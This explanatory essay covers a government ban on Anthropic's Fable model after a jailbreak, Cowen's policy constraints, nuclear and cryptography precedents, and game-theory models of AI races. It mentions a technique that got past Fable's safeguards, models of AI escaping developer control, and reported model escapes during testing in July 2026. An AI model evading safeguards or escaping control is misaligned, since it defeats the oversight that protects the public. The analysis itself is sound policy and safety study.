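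Officials required a fix before Fable could return. Mowshowitz called this impossible because a model has to recognise insecure code to write secure code. He thought Anthropic could satisfy the government only by crippling Fable's ability to program. He was partly wrong, because Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. But the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to the older Opus 4.8.

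Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than AI regulators because they can measure whether a plant has enriched its uranium for a reactor or for a bomb. An AI model that repairs a software flaw must first be able to find it, and attackers need that same ability. Regulators can still limit what models do, but any limit will deny help to some defenders or leave it available to some attackers.

Anthropic has proposed that developers and governments grade jailbreaks by severity. The grade would depend on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. A shared scale might have prevented the ban, or at least made the two sides argue about the same thing. Since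 Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, a government would want its own testers to do the grading.

### The case for the ban

The ban looks most reasonable in light of what officials knew on 12 June. A model with dangerous hacking skills had been on public sale for three days. A large technology company had got past some of its safeguards, and nobody knew how much further the method would go. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the ban, concede that a failure of the safeguards could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems. A mistaken shutdown loses money and goodwill, but Anthropic could reverse it in a day, while nobody can reverse the theft of a bank's records. Export officials reason similarly when they refuse to license a doubtful sale of centrifuge parts without proof that the buyer wants a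 bomb.

The government also had no better option. Compliance with the executive order on testing was voluntary, and Anthropic had already turned down a request to pause. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but Congress had not created one. Mowshowitz, a fierce critic of the ban, agrees that the White House must be able to have a model taken offline and that it deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. He also thinks Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable when officials asked.

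Business Standard compares a leap in AI with the arrival of nuclear weapons and lists four assumptions a government makes when it restricts a model this way: officials can judge the danger quickly, developers will obey, the technology won't leak, and nobody else will reproduce it. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and the weights were still on servers it controlled, so the order could take effect at once. The other two assumptions were much weaker, because officials apparently misjudged the Amazon report and other developers already sold models with the abilities in question.

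Nationality was the wrong test for this danger, because a jailbreak works just as well for a criminal in Ohio as for one in Moscow. The restriction on foreigners seems to have followed from the legal tool, since the Commerce Department licenses exports and had no comparable power to recall software at home. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls the order "tantamount to a blanket ban", because nobody could quickly separate foreign users from American ones for a widely distributed product. This made the order more effective, since Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners and the model was therefore kept from American hackers too.

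*Donald Trump's blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026) raises the possibility that the government simply wanted to punish the company, with which the Pentagon was already in court. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, asked how people would have reacted if a President Kamala Harris had imposed indefinite export controls on Elon Musk's model Grok without disclosing a reason. His question is a good check on partisanship, and it shows why a power like this needs published criteria. But it doesn't settle whether the government was right to worry. Officials had mentioned a period of weeks from the start, and had first asked for a voluntary pause.

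The treatment of OpenAI also counts against the theory of a private feud. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House asked OpenAI in the same month to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. OpenAI accepted a limited release but objected to the process becoming "the long-term default". The government may have treated Anthropic more harshly because it refused, because officials disliked it, or both.

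### Cowen's six constraints

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, responded to the ban on his blog. In *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, a Free Press column on the same events, he discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. This connects him to one side, but most of his reasoning doesn't depend on trusting him.

The Marginal Revolution post *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* lists six constraints on what the US government can do about models like these. The list doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but comparing it with eighty years of US nuclear export policy helps separate the problems peculiar to AI from those governments have faced before.

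**AI companies need investors, foreign customers and foreign staff.** Cowen writes that the government needs the main AI companies to stay in business and wants their share offerings to go well, yet a ban makes it harder for them to win customers and recruit staff from abroad. He also asks how American multinationals are supposed to use the best systems in their foreign offices. The nuclear weapons programme ran on public money and did not face these problems. Investors have so far been more forgiving than Cowen's list might suggest, as Anthropic's record listing in November showed. But the ban was a mild test because it lasted only eighteen days. A permanent ban would have ended the company's foreign income from its best products.

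His point about staff applies to both technologies. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by MacroPolo, a research group, in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. They add that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. They conclude that the ban denied most engineers access to their own models. That conclusion goes too far, because many people born abroad have since become citizens. But such a rule would also have hurt the Manhattan Project. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, a year after Italy had declared war on the United States. The Army managed the risk by investigating people individually, which takes longer than a blanket ban but excludes fewer physicists.

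**Washington wants to reward friendly countries with access to American AI models.** That means letting some foreigners use them, and Cowen thinks it is very hard to control what they do afterwards. Nuclear exporters have faced the same problem. From the 1950s the United States offered other countries help with civil nuclear power in return for promises of peaceful use. India then made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. An AI company has an advantage over those suppliers because it can see each request and refuse the next one. Anthropic, for example, kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate abuse. But a company can't take back what a customer has already learned, or the answers that a rival has collected to train its own model.

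**The United States has to stay ahead of China.** This aim differs from that of nuclear export controls, which try to keep countries without a bomb from getting one. It is also unclear whether the ban put the US lead at risk. Mowshowitz relays a report that a more capable version of Mythos finished training during the ban, and he thinks an embargo on sales might even speed up development slightly by freeing computers that would otherwise serve customers. That is plausible over a few weeks, but over a year the lost revenue and the excluded engineers would probably outweigh that gain.

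The ban did more immediate damage to defence. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, argues in posts quoted by Mowshowitz in *Fable #6* that American developers will now have to refuse many more requests about security. Companies in the trusted group will still get help, but he says they can't build products for others on the restricted models, so security start-ups will turn to Chinese models. Anthropic's admission about its new classifier supports his claim about refusals. His claim about start-ups is a forecast, and Anthropic said it would refine the classifier to block fewer harmless requests. His argument still deserves weight, because withholding a hacking model also withholds help from the people repairing the software, whereas refusing to export enrichment equipment doesn't leave any city less protected.

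**A citizenship rule is hard to enforce.** Cowen points out that a foreign agent could fake his citizenship or hire a disloyal American to type the questions. An American accomplice is less useful to a country that wants a bomb, because he still has to get fissile material and move it across a border. The government can also vet the people who handle nuclear secrets, since there are few of them. With more time, Anthropic could have checked passports, as banks do, which would have stopped casual users but not an intelligence service, presumably the user that most worried the officials.

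Cowen believes that the government could not nationalise the AI companies and operate them effectively. It avoided this problem with nuclear weapons by owning the laboratories and hiring others to run them. The University of California, for example, managed Los Alamos for decades. That arrangement would be harder to copy in an industry that replaces its main product every few months and pays for the next one out of sales. An export ban doesn't require nationalisation, so this constraint matters mainly because it limits what a government could threaten if a company refused to obey.

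In Cowen's view, Chinese and other open-weight models were considerably behind the best closed ones in June but were improving at a reasonable pace. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest here, because model weights, unlike enriched uranium, can be downloaded. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to six months, so a ban on a closed model would delay access to similar capabilities by that long. The delay may be worthwhile if defenders use it well, which was the official justification for the lockdown.

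### Cowen's forecast, and whether his views fit together

Cowen suggested in the same post that the government would probably strengthen some of its own systems, take further precautions and then allow a re-release, perhaps with added safeguards. Most of this had happened by 1 July, though outsiders can't tell how much the government strengthened its systems. He also expected this to happen again, because he doubts that anyone can build a model that can't be jailbroken. The request to OpenAI came within two weeks of the ban, but it only partly confirms his forecast because it concerned an unreleased model and was not a recall. He predicted that each episode would weaken both the companies and the government, which is hard to see in Anthropic's finances but easier to see in the government's reputation abroad.

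Cowen argues that because no safeguard is perfect, actions like the ban "will not succeed in making us safer". His premise is sound, and Anthropic accepts it too, but a delay can help even if safeguards remain imperfect. If the power companies repair their worst flaws while a model is offline for a few weeks, a jailbreak found later will do less harm. Cowen's argument works well against an indefinite ban, but to rule out a short one he would have to show that nobody used the time or that the loss to defenders was greater than the gain.

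He also says he is willing to reject "safetyism" and accept the unpleasant consequences. He doesn't say how bad those consequences would have to be to change his mind, and much of his disagreement with supporters of strong controls depends on that. Someone who expects AI to cause damaging but recoverable hacking incidents can comfortably take his position, but not someone who expects it to help a small group release a pandemic, even if all six of his constraints are correct.

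Cowen had earlier proposed treating AI as the United States treated nuclear weapons, by securing an American lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner replied by seeking a course between a permanent halt and an unrestrained race. In March 2026 Cowen argued against both slowing AI and nationalising its developers. Cowen's two positions are consistent if the lead comes from speed, and speed comes from private companies that can hire and sell worldwide. On that theory, the June ban weakened the lead it was meant to protect.

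The nuclear precedent does little to support this theory. The American lead of 1945 came from a secret state project that sold nothing, and in 1946 Congress ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, a wartime partner. Cowen adopts the goal of nuclear policy but not its methods. He may be right to do so, because companies finance AI so differently, but then the case for his strategy has to rest on the economics of AI.

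Gaining a lead by selling widely also conflicts somewhat with using access as a tool of power, because a government can't bargain with access it has no right to withhold. Cowen could answer that he was describing what officials want, without endorsing it. He doesn't explain in the post what legal power, if any, he would leave them.

### Reactions abroad

In his Free Press column, Cowen warned that if the United States blocks exports of models, "some countries may delay AI adoption, while others will lean toward China" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Some Links*, 2026). Other developers saw an opportunity. The day after the ban, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised access to it without borders. The next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government released an open model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promised customers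 of its Fugu Ultra "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Later in June, the Chinese security firm 360 presented a tool called Tulongfeng as a rival to Mythos, according to the blog mjtsai (2026).

Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the first three of these as responses to the ban. The advertising was a response, but models take time to train, so the developers must have been preparing these products before the ban. They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise also came before the ban, and low prices could explain a good deal of it.

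The critics have a stronger point when they say that a deployed model "is not enriched uranium that can be physically contained with no consequences". Anthropic contained Fable easily, but customers who had built their work around it lost the service on a Friday night and learned that it could happen again. Enriched uranium has customers too, and the United States once lost many of them. In 1974 it stopped taking new orders for reactor fuel enrichment because its plants were fully booked, and four years later Congress tightened the conditions on nuclear exports. European enrichment companies, which were already building their own plants, gained business from buyers who no longer trusted the American supply. Britain, cut off from American weapons research, had built its own bomb by 1952. This history supports the critics, because an unreliable exporter gives its allies a reason to become independent,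 whatever the product.

Countries that lean towards China may find its supply unreliable as well. Business Standard reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry met large Chinese technology companies to discuss whether and how to restrict exports of their best models. Officials also wanted to limit who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups, and legal scholars had discussed a law that would let Beijing confine frontier systems to the domestic market or withhold them from the public. These were only plans, but if China adopted them, its companies would presumably stop publishing the weights of their best models, which would loosen Cowen's sixth constraint. An American ban would then gain more time than the June ban did.

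The United States went back to controlling hardware, most recently in November, when it moved against chip sales to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. Remote customers pose some of the same difficulty for that policy, but it restricts a physical product that a seller has to ship.

### The comparison with cryptography

Several critics think a different precedent explains the ban better than nuclear weapons do. *Donald Trump's blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* compares it with American restrictions on public-key cryptography from the 1970s to the 1990s. Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met exchange messages that nobody else can read, and now protects almost every online payment. The government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. Federal investigators pursued Philip Zimmermann for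 years after his encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet, and dropped the case in 1996.

Opponents of the rules mocked them with a T-shirt that carried a few lines of encryption code and a warning that the shirt was a munition. Moussouris had this in mind when she said she felt like making shirts with "fix this code" on the front. The mathematics of encryption was public, and programmers in other countries could write the software themselves, so the controls mostly hurt American sellers. Companies such as Netscape had to offer foreigners a version of their browser with deliberately weak keys. In 2000 the government gave up most of the restrictions. Fifteen years later researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys, and that attackers could exploit this against users anywhere, including Americans.

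Fable resembles cryptography more than it resembles a bomb in several ways. Both are general-purpose products made by private companies, and defenders need them at least as much as attackers do. Foreigners could also get everything the Amazon technique produced from other models, including a Chinese one. The more cautious Fable that Anthropic brought back in July is roughly comparable to the weaker export browser, although Americans got the cautious Fable as well.

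But the comparison leaves out an advantage the government had with Fable. Anthropic recalled the model in an evening because it still held the only weights, whereas no order could bring back Zimmermann's program once it was on the internet. In this respect, a closed model is easier to restrict than either cryptography or uranium. The possible harm also differs, because encryption hides what criminals do, while a model like Mythos 5 can find a security flaw and write the attack.

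The courts may also treat encryption code and model weights differently. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that encryption source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Programmers had written that code to communicate ideas to one another. No person wrote a model's weights or can read them, and a reader commenting on *The Once And Future Fable #5* thought it highly unlikely that the Supreme Court would protect every use of a model as expression. Anthropic never asked a court to decide the question, and the next developer to receive such a letter may have to.

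## How a race changes incentives: the models

Cowen treats AI as a race when he says that the United States has to stay ahead of China. So does a developer who says that if it slowed down, a less careful rival would get there first. Both imply that someone who wants everyone to go slowly may still do best by going fast. Game theorists can test whether that follows by listing each side's options, putting a value on every combination of choices, and working out what each side would choose if it wanted the most for itself.

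### Arms races and technology races

A technology race has a finish line, or the competitors believe it has one, whereas an arms race has none because each rival keeps building weapons in response to the other's. The Manhattan Project began as a technology race against Germany, and the arms race started once the Soviet Union also had the bomb.

Most scholars class AI competition as a technology race because AI has so many uses besides weapons, though Hatz notes that they agree it could include an arms race in military applications. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, adds that the leading companies seek profit and measure their success by revenue and market share. The motive matters when modeling a race because second place is acceptable to a company that wants revenue but not to a state that expects the winner to dominate it.

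*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) states that no AI arms race exists, but warns that competitors who believe there is one may cut corners on testing. This warning is consistent with game theory, in which each player responds to what it expects the other to do.

### One table, two games

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each race or hold back. Higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
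|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because each side gains by breaking a promise to hold back even when it is certain that the other will keep one. The two need some outside penalty for racing, or a long relationship in which cheating today leaves the cheater worse off later.

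*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a table of this kind and then rejects it. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the prize, and that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race.

If winning is dangerous because a developer in a hurry may lose control of what it builds, the lone racer's payoff might fall from 4 to 2 while the other payoffs stay the same. If B races, A should still race, because it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. But if B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. Mutual racing is still stable, but mutual restraint is now stable too. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to go after a hare alone.

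A's best choice now depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. An inspector who raises each side's confidence in the other from 40 to 60 per cent can move both from racing to restraint without threatening anyone. Greater confidence could never do this in the prisoner's dilemma.

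### How dangerous winning has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out when one game turns into the other. Let *W* be the value of winning with the AI under control, *D* the size of the loss if the winner loses control, and *q* the chance of that happening. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. A lone builder's expected payoff is (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50 per cent if *D* equals *W*, 10 per cent if *D* is nine times *W*, and 1 per cent if *D* is 99 times *W*.

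That formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to a rival, although fear of losing is the usual argument for racing. The post treats this as a reason for optimism, but the harm of losing still affects how much the two sides need to trust each other. Suppose a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and defeat is exactly as bad as winning is good. When the chance of losing control is 11 per cent, just over the threshold, each side has to be about 90 per cent sure that the other will hold back. When the chance is 20 per cent, each side needs to be only 44 per cent sure, but this rises to 62 per cent if defeat is three times as bad as winning is good. So the post is right that an agreement can be stable at fairly low levels of danger, but near the threshold it would take extraordinarily good inspection. The post concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part.

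Both sides also have to believe that the danger exceeds the threshold. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 1 per cent and thinks disaster only nine times as bad as winning is good will race whatever its rival does. The rival will then race too, however worried it is. The post's evidence on beliefs comes mainly from the heads of Western companies. Amodei and Elon Musk have put the danger at 10 per cent or more, Hassabis has called it probably non-negligible, and Altman has said only that it isn't zero. The post also cites remarks by Xi Jinping about loss of control, but describes them as hard to interpret.

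*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In its model, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether a country waits or deploys, because the same loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. The same cancellation occurs in the LessWrong game when A is certain that B will race. A then faces the loss *qD* whether or not it races, so only the better odds of winning affect its choice. If A expects B to hold back, A's choice decides whether there is a disaster at all, so the size of the disaster matters a great deal. The two works differ more in what they assume rivals can expect of each other than in their mathematics.

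### Trading safety for speed

Real developers have more than two options, since they can take a little more care or a little less. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model that choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. (They call it an arms race, although by the definitions above it is a technology race.) Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so adding safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

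A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's system works, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let *d* be the leader's advantage (the paper writes it as ∆). Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, it has to make up the difference in capability by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, and it can then expect about *s* − *d*. Overtaking pays when

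*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The highest safety level at which the leader can still win is therefore *d*/*e*, or full safety if that fraction is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still win, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, it can choose 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. If enmity is 0.3 or lower, the leader can be completely safe. The more capable team wins in all these cases, so the follower's threat to cut corners changes only how dangerous the winning system is.

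Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know more or less about each other. Applying the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities lie anywhere between 0 and 2, gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

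Knowing where the teams stand is dangerous in this model because a close runner-up can see that it could win by taking a risk, and the leader has to respond. A team that knows nothing about these positions can't tell a close race from an easy one. A small cut to safety raises its chance of winning only slightly, and if it was going to win anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely.

Complete ignorance is always the safest case in the model, but which of the other two is safer varies. If enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. For example, with enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, two teams cause a disaster 67 per cent of the time with full information and 78 per cent with private information.

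Extra teams usually add danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms mean more danger, because when an industry's resources are split among more firms, less of the total goes to safety and more to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Under both models, a government has some reason to let developers merge, though a merger would also give one company more power.

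The weakest assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* is that each team chooses once. In the model, a team can't respond to what its rivals do or wait until it understands the technology better.

### When safety work adds danger

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the competitors can wait. Two states learn about a technology over time, advancing at random through three levels of knowledge. At the third level, they have mastered it and nothing can go wrong. Before that, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or (from the second level) deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 in a disaster. Since *e* is below 1,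 even bitter enemies would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

In one of the paper's examples, enmity is fairly low at 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have.

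If engineers cut the chance that a deployment causes disaster from 21 to 16 per cent, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 to about 17 per cent under the paper's settings, because states that would have waited now deploy. Further safety improvements reduce the overall risk, which falls back to about 5 per cent once the chance per deployment reaches 5 per cent. Economists call this response to greater safety risk compensation, and another example is drivers going faster because they have better brakes.

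Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they add up to a large one, or work on making a less powerful version safe so that states choose it. The first suggestion is very hard to follow because a researcher can't tell whether a government would deploy without the improvement. If it would, keeping the improvement secret only makes the deployment more dangerous. This is consistent with the model, in which safety work is more likely to reduce total risk when enmity is high and states are already deploying their most powerful versions.

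Hatz cites this model for the particular dangers of closely matched competitors, but in the model, a laggard that catches up can make the race either more or less dangerous. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard waits. The danger then rises when the laggard catches up, because both states start deploying. But a laggard that hates its rival and has a decent chance of winning will gamble on technology it barely understands. If that laggard catches up, the danger falls, because it can now get the same performance from a version it understands better. Using the model to judge whether America should try to widen its lead over China would first require knowing how much each country fears the other's success, and how far the one behind could get by taking risks.

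In both this model and *Racing to the Precipice*, greater enmity never reduces the danger. This result is more robust than any about leads or information, and it supports diplomacy even between governments that won't agree to limit AI.

### Models from 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing the frontier, meaning slowing development so that safety research could catch up. His call prompted a new economic model within two weeks. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to the maximum. Its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, slower than the maximum speed of development. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge,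 both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

The firms can race for ever, or they can pace themselves. If they pace themselves, the leader waits for safety knowledge and for its rival, and the two then advance together as fast as safety allows. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. Which patterns are equilibria depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that sums up how much danger two racing firms would face. Below, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of maximum speed, *α* is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* is how strongly its rival's progress lowers that profit.

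- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between that figure and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are.
- If it is higher still, pacing is an equilibrium and racing for ever is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety advancing at half the maximum speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, the firms face another stag hunt. Both would be better off if both paced, but neither will slow down against a rival set on racing, because it would end up with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start.

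If safety advances at nine-tenths of the maximum speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so much smaller dangers are enough to make pacing stable. Faster safety research has this effect because it lets paced firms grow faster, so they give up less by pacing. The warning from Stafford and colleagues concerns a different kind of safety work, which makes an overhasty system less likely to cause a disaster. In this model, such work lowers the hazard, and a low enough hazard leaves racing as the only stable outcome, which is consistent with their warning.

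The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model may also start too late. If capability is already far beyond safety knowledge, the leader in the pacing equilibrium keeps racing, because it would have to give up too much growth to wait, and waiting would take a long time to remove the danger.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can develop a model unseen can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if rivals see each other's new models soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside a company and report on its unreleased models. *Racing to the Precipice* implies that teams are safer knowing less, but its teams never get to respond to each other. In a race that lasts for years, a developer's ability to catch a rival cheating probably matters more than the temptation it feels on learning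 that the race is close, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to policy on transparency.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much racing raises the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, three developers go through a takeoff period, which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If they follow a common rule on how much of their compute goes to research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

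Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the competition so that the developers would choose to race that fast. Because these figures are inputs, his results are not evidence that AI is that dangerous. They are more useful for separating two reasons why developers hurry. One is the prize for arriving first, and the other is that each developer bears only a third of the danger its speed creates. Gan can remove these reasons from the model in either order. Averaged over both orders, competition for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the extra risk. That share drops to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

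Gan finds that a single developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all three, because its rivals slow down less than it does. Requiring every developer to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, five times the starting level, cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 per cent. The developers' speed matters more than the share of compute they spend on safety, because safety knowledge takes time to build up.

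Gan's oddest result is that if every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. He admits that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too. He also considers only catastrophes in which AI escapes its developers' control. Open publication looks much worse to someone who worries about criminals using the findings.

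### Where the danger lies in a nuclear race

In all these models, the danger comes from developing or deploying the technology. The United States faced little danger of that kind when it won the race for the atomic bomb. Physicists had worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If they had been right, building it would have been a stag hunt, because even the winner would have died. They calculated that ignition was very unlikely, though they stayed worried until the first test in 1945. The main danger came later, from what states might do with finished weapons or fail to prevent.

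States did trade safety for advantage at that later stage. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower secretly authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if Soviet forces invaded. He wanted them to be able to act if communications failed, though he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war.

The LessWrong post accordingly treats nuclear rivalry as two games, one about building weapons and one about using them. Suppose that building weapons costs 1, and that a state which has them alone can take 2 from its rival. The lone builder gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1, so building is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second game, both get 0 if neither strikes. A state that strikes a restrained rival suffers retaliation and gets −2. If both strike, each gets −4, slightly better than the −5 for a state that is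 hit without striking. Neither side wants to strike unless it expects the other to, which makes this game a stag hunt. The superpowers both built weapons, which left each worse off than if neither had, but they have so far avoided nuclear war.

Hunter Ash, whom the post quotes, thinks this is why nuclear history can't help with AI. A state can build a bomb and leave it in a silo, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics believe, building it and "firing" it are the same act. The two sides then have no later stage at which to restrain each other. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom well above 50 per cent. He is right that the later stage disappears, but the danger then falls on the builder too, which can make the building stage a stag hunt. His figure of 50 per cent follows only if the loss from disaster is no larger than the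 gain from winning.

The answer also depends on which danger is being considered. A model that is very good at breaking into networks can be kept on its owner's servers, and it causes most of its harm when someone uses it. A state that builds one gains a weapon at little risk to itself, so building it resembles the nuclear prisoner's dilemma. Winning the race is bad for the winner only if there is a danger of losing control of the model. The escapes during testing in July 2026 show that this danger has begun to appear on a small scale, but a government that regards them as ordinary security failures will still think the race is worth winning.

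All the models except Fudenberg and Koh's also give the competition an end point. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Stafford and colleagues, the first success settles everything, and a laggard can't sabotage the leader. The first success didn't settle the nuclear race, since latecomers still got most of the benefit of a bomb, and it hasn't settled the competition in AI so far. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms have no finishing line and profit from whatever lead they hold, describes today's developers better. The winner-takes-all models apply if superintelligence would give the first state to build it a permanent advantage.

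## What actual races show, and the limits of calling AI a race

Models of races usually assume that each side has a rival that is trying to win. During the Second World War and again in the late 1950s, the United States spent heavily to beat a rival that was doing far less than American officials feared. In between, the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb years sooner than American officials expected.

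### The race against Germany

The German war office had a secret nuclear project by the spring of 1939, a few months after the discovery of fission. Physicists who had fled Hitler had good reason to fear that he would get the bomb first. Even so, the American response was slow, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). President Roosevelt set up a uranium committee in October 1939, but the government spent only about $15 million over the next three years. The all-out effort began in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge. The Manhattan Project spent more than 100 times as much over the following three years, and by June 1944 it employed about 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand.

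By the time Groves took over, Germany had decided not to try to build a bomb. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, heard from his physicists that one would take years, and he left them with a modest research programme. He was right about the timing, since even the United States, with far more money and no enemy bombing, didn't test its first bomb until ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

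The German physicists also made mistakes. They measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and ruled it out for reactors. That left them dependent on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They also stacked their uranium in layers and did not try the much better lattice arrangement until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

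The Allies knew little of this. Ord finds it surprising that they spied so little on the German programme, since fear of it was a main reason for their own. After the landings in Normandy, American agents rushed ahead of the troops to find out how far the Germans had got, and papers captured in Strasbourg that November showed that they were far from building a bomb. An earlier search would have cost almost nothing compared with the $1.83 billion that the United States spent on the bomb. It might not have changed the decision, since failing to find a project doesn't prove that none exists, but officials would have learned from it how much danger they needed to accept for the sake of speed.

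Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944, had joined the project to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he says that he came to doubt whether his presence was justified, but stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut to a bomb. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up on building one long before, so he resigned and went back to England.

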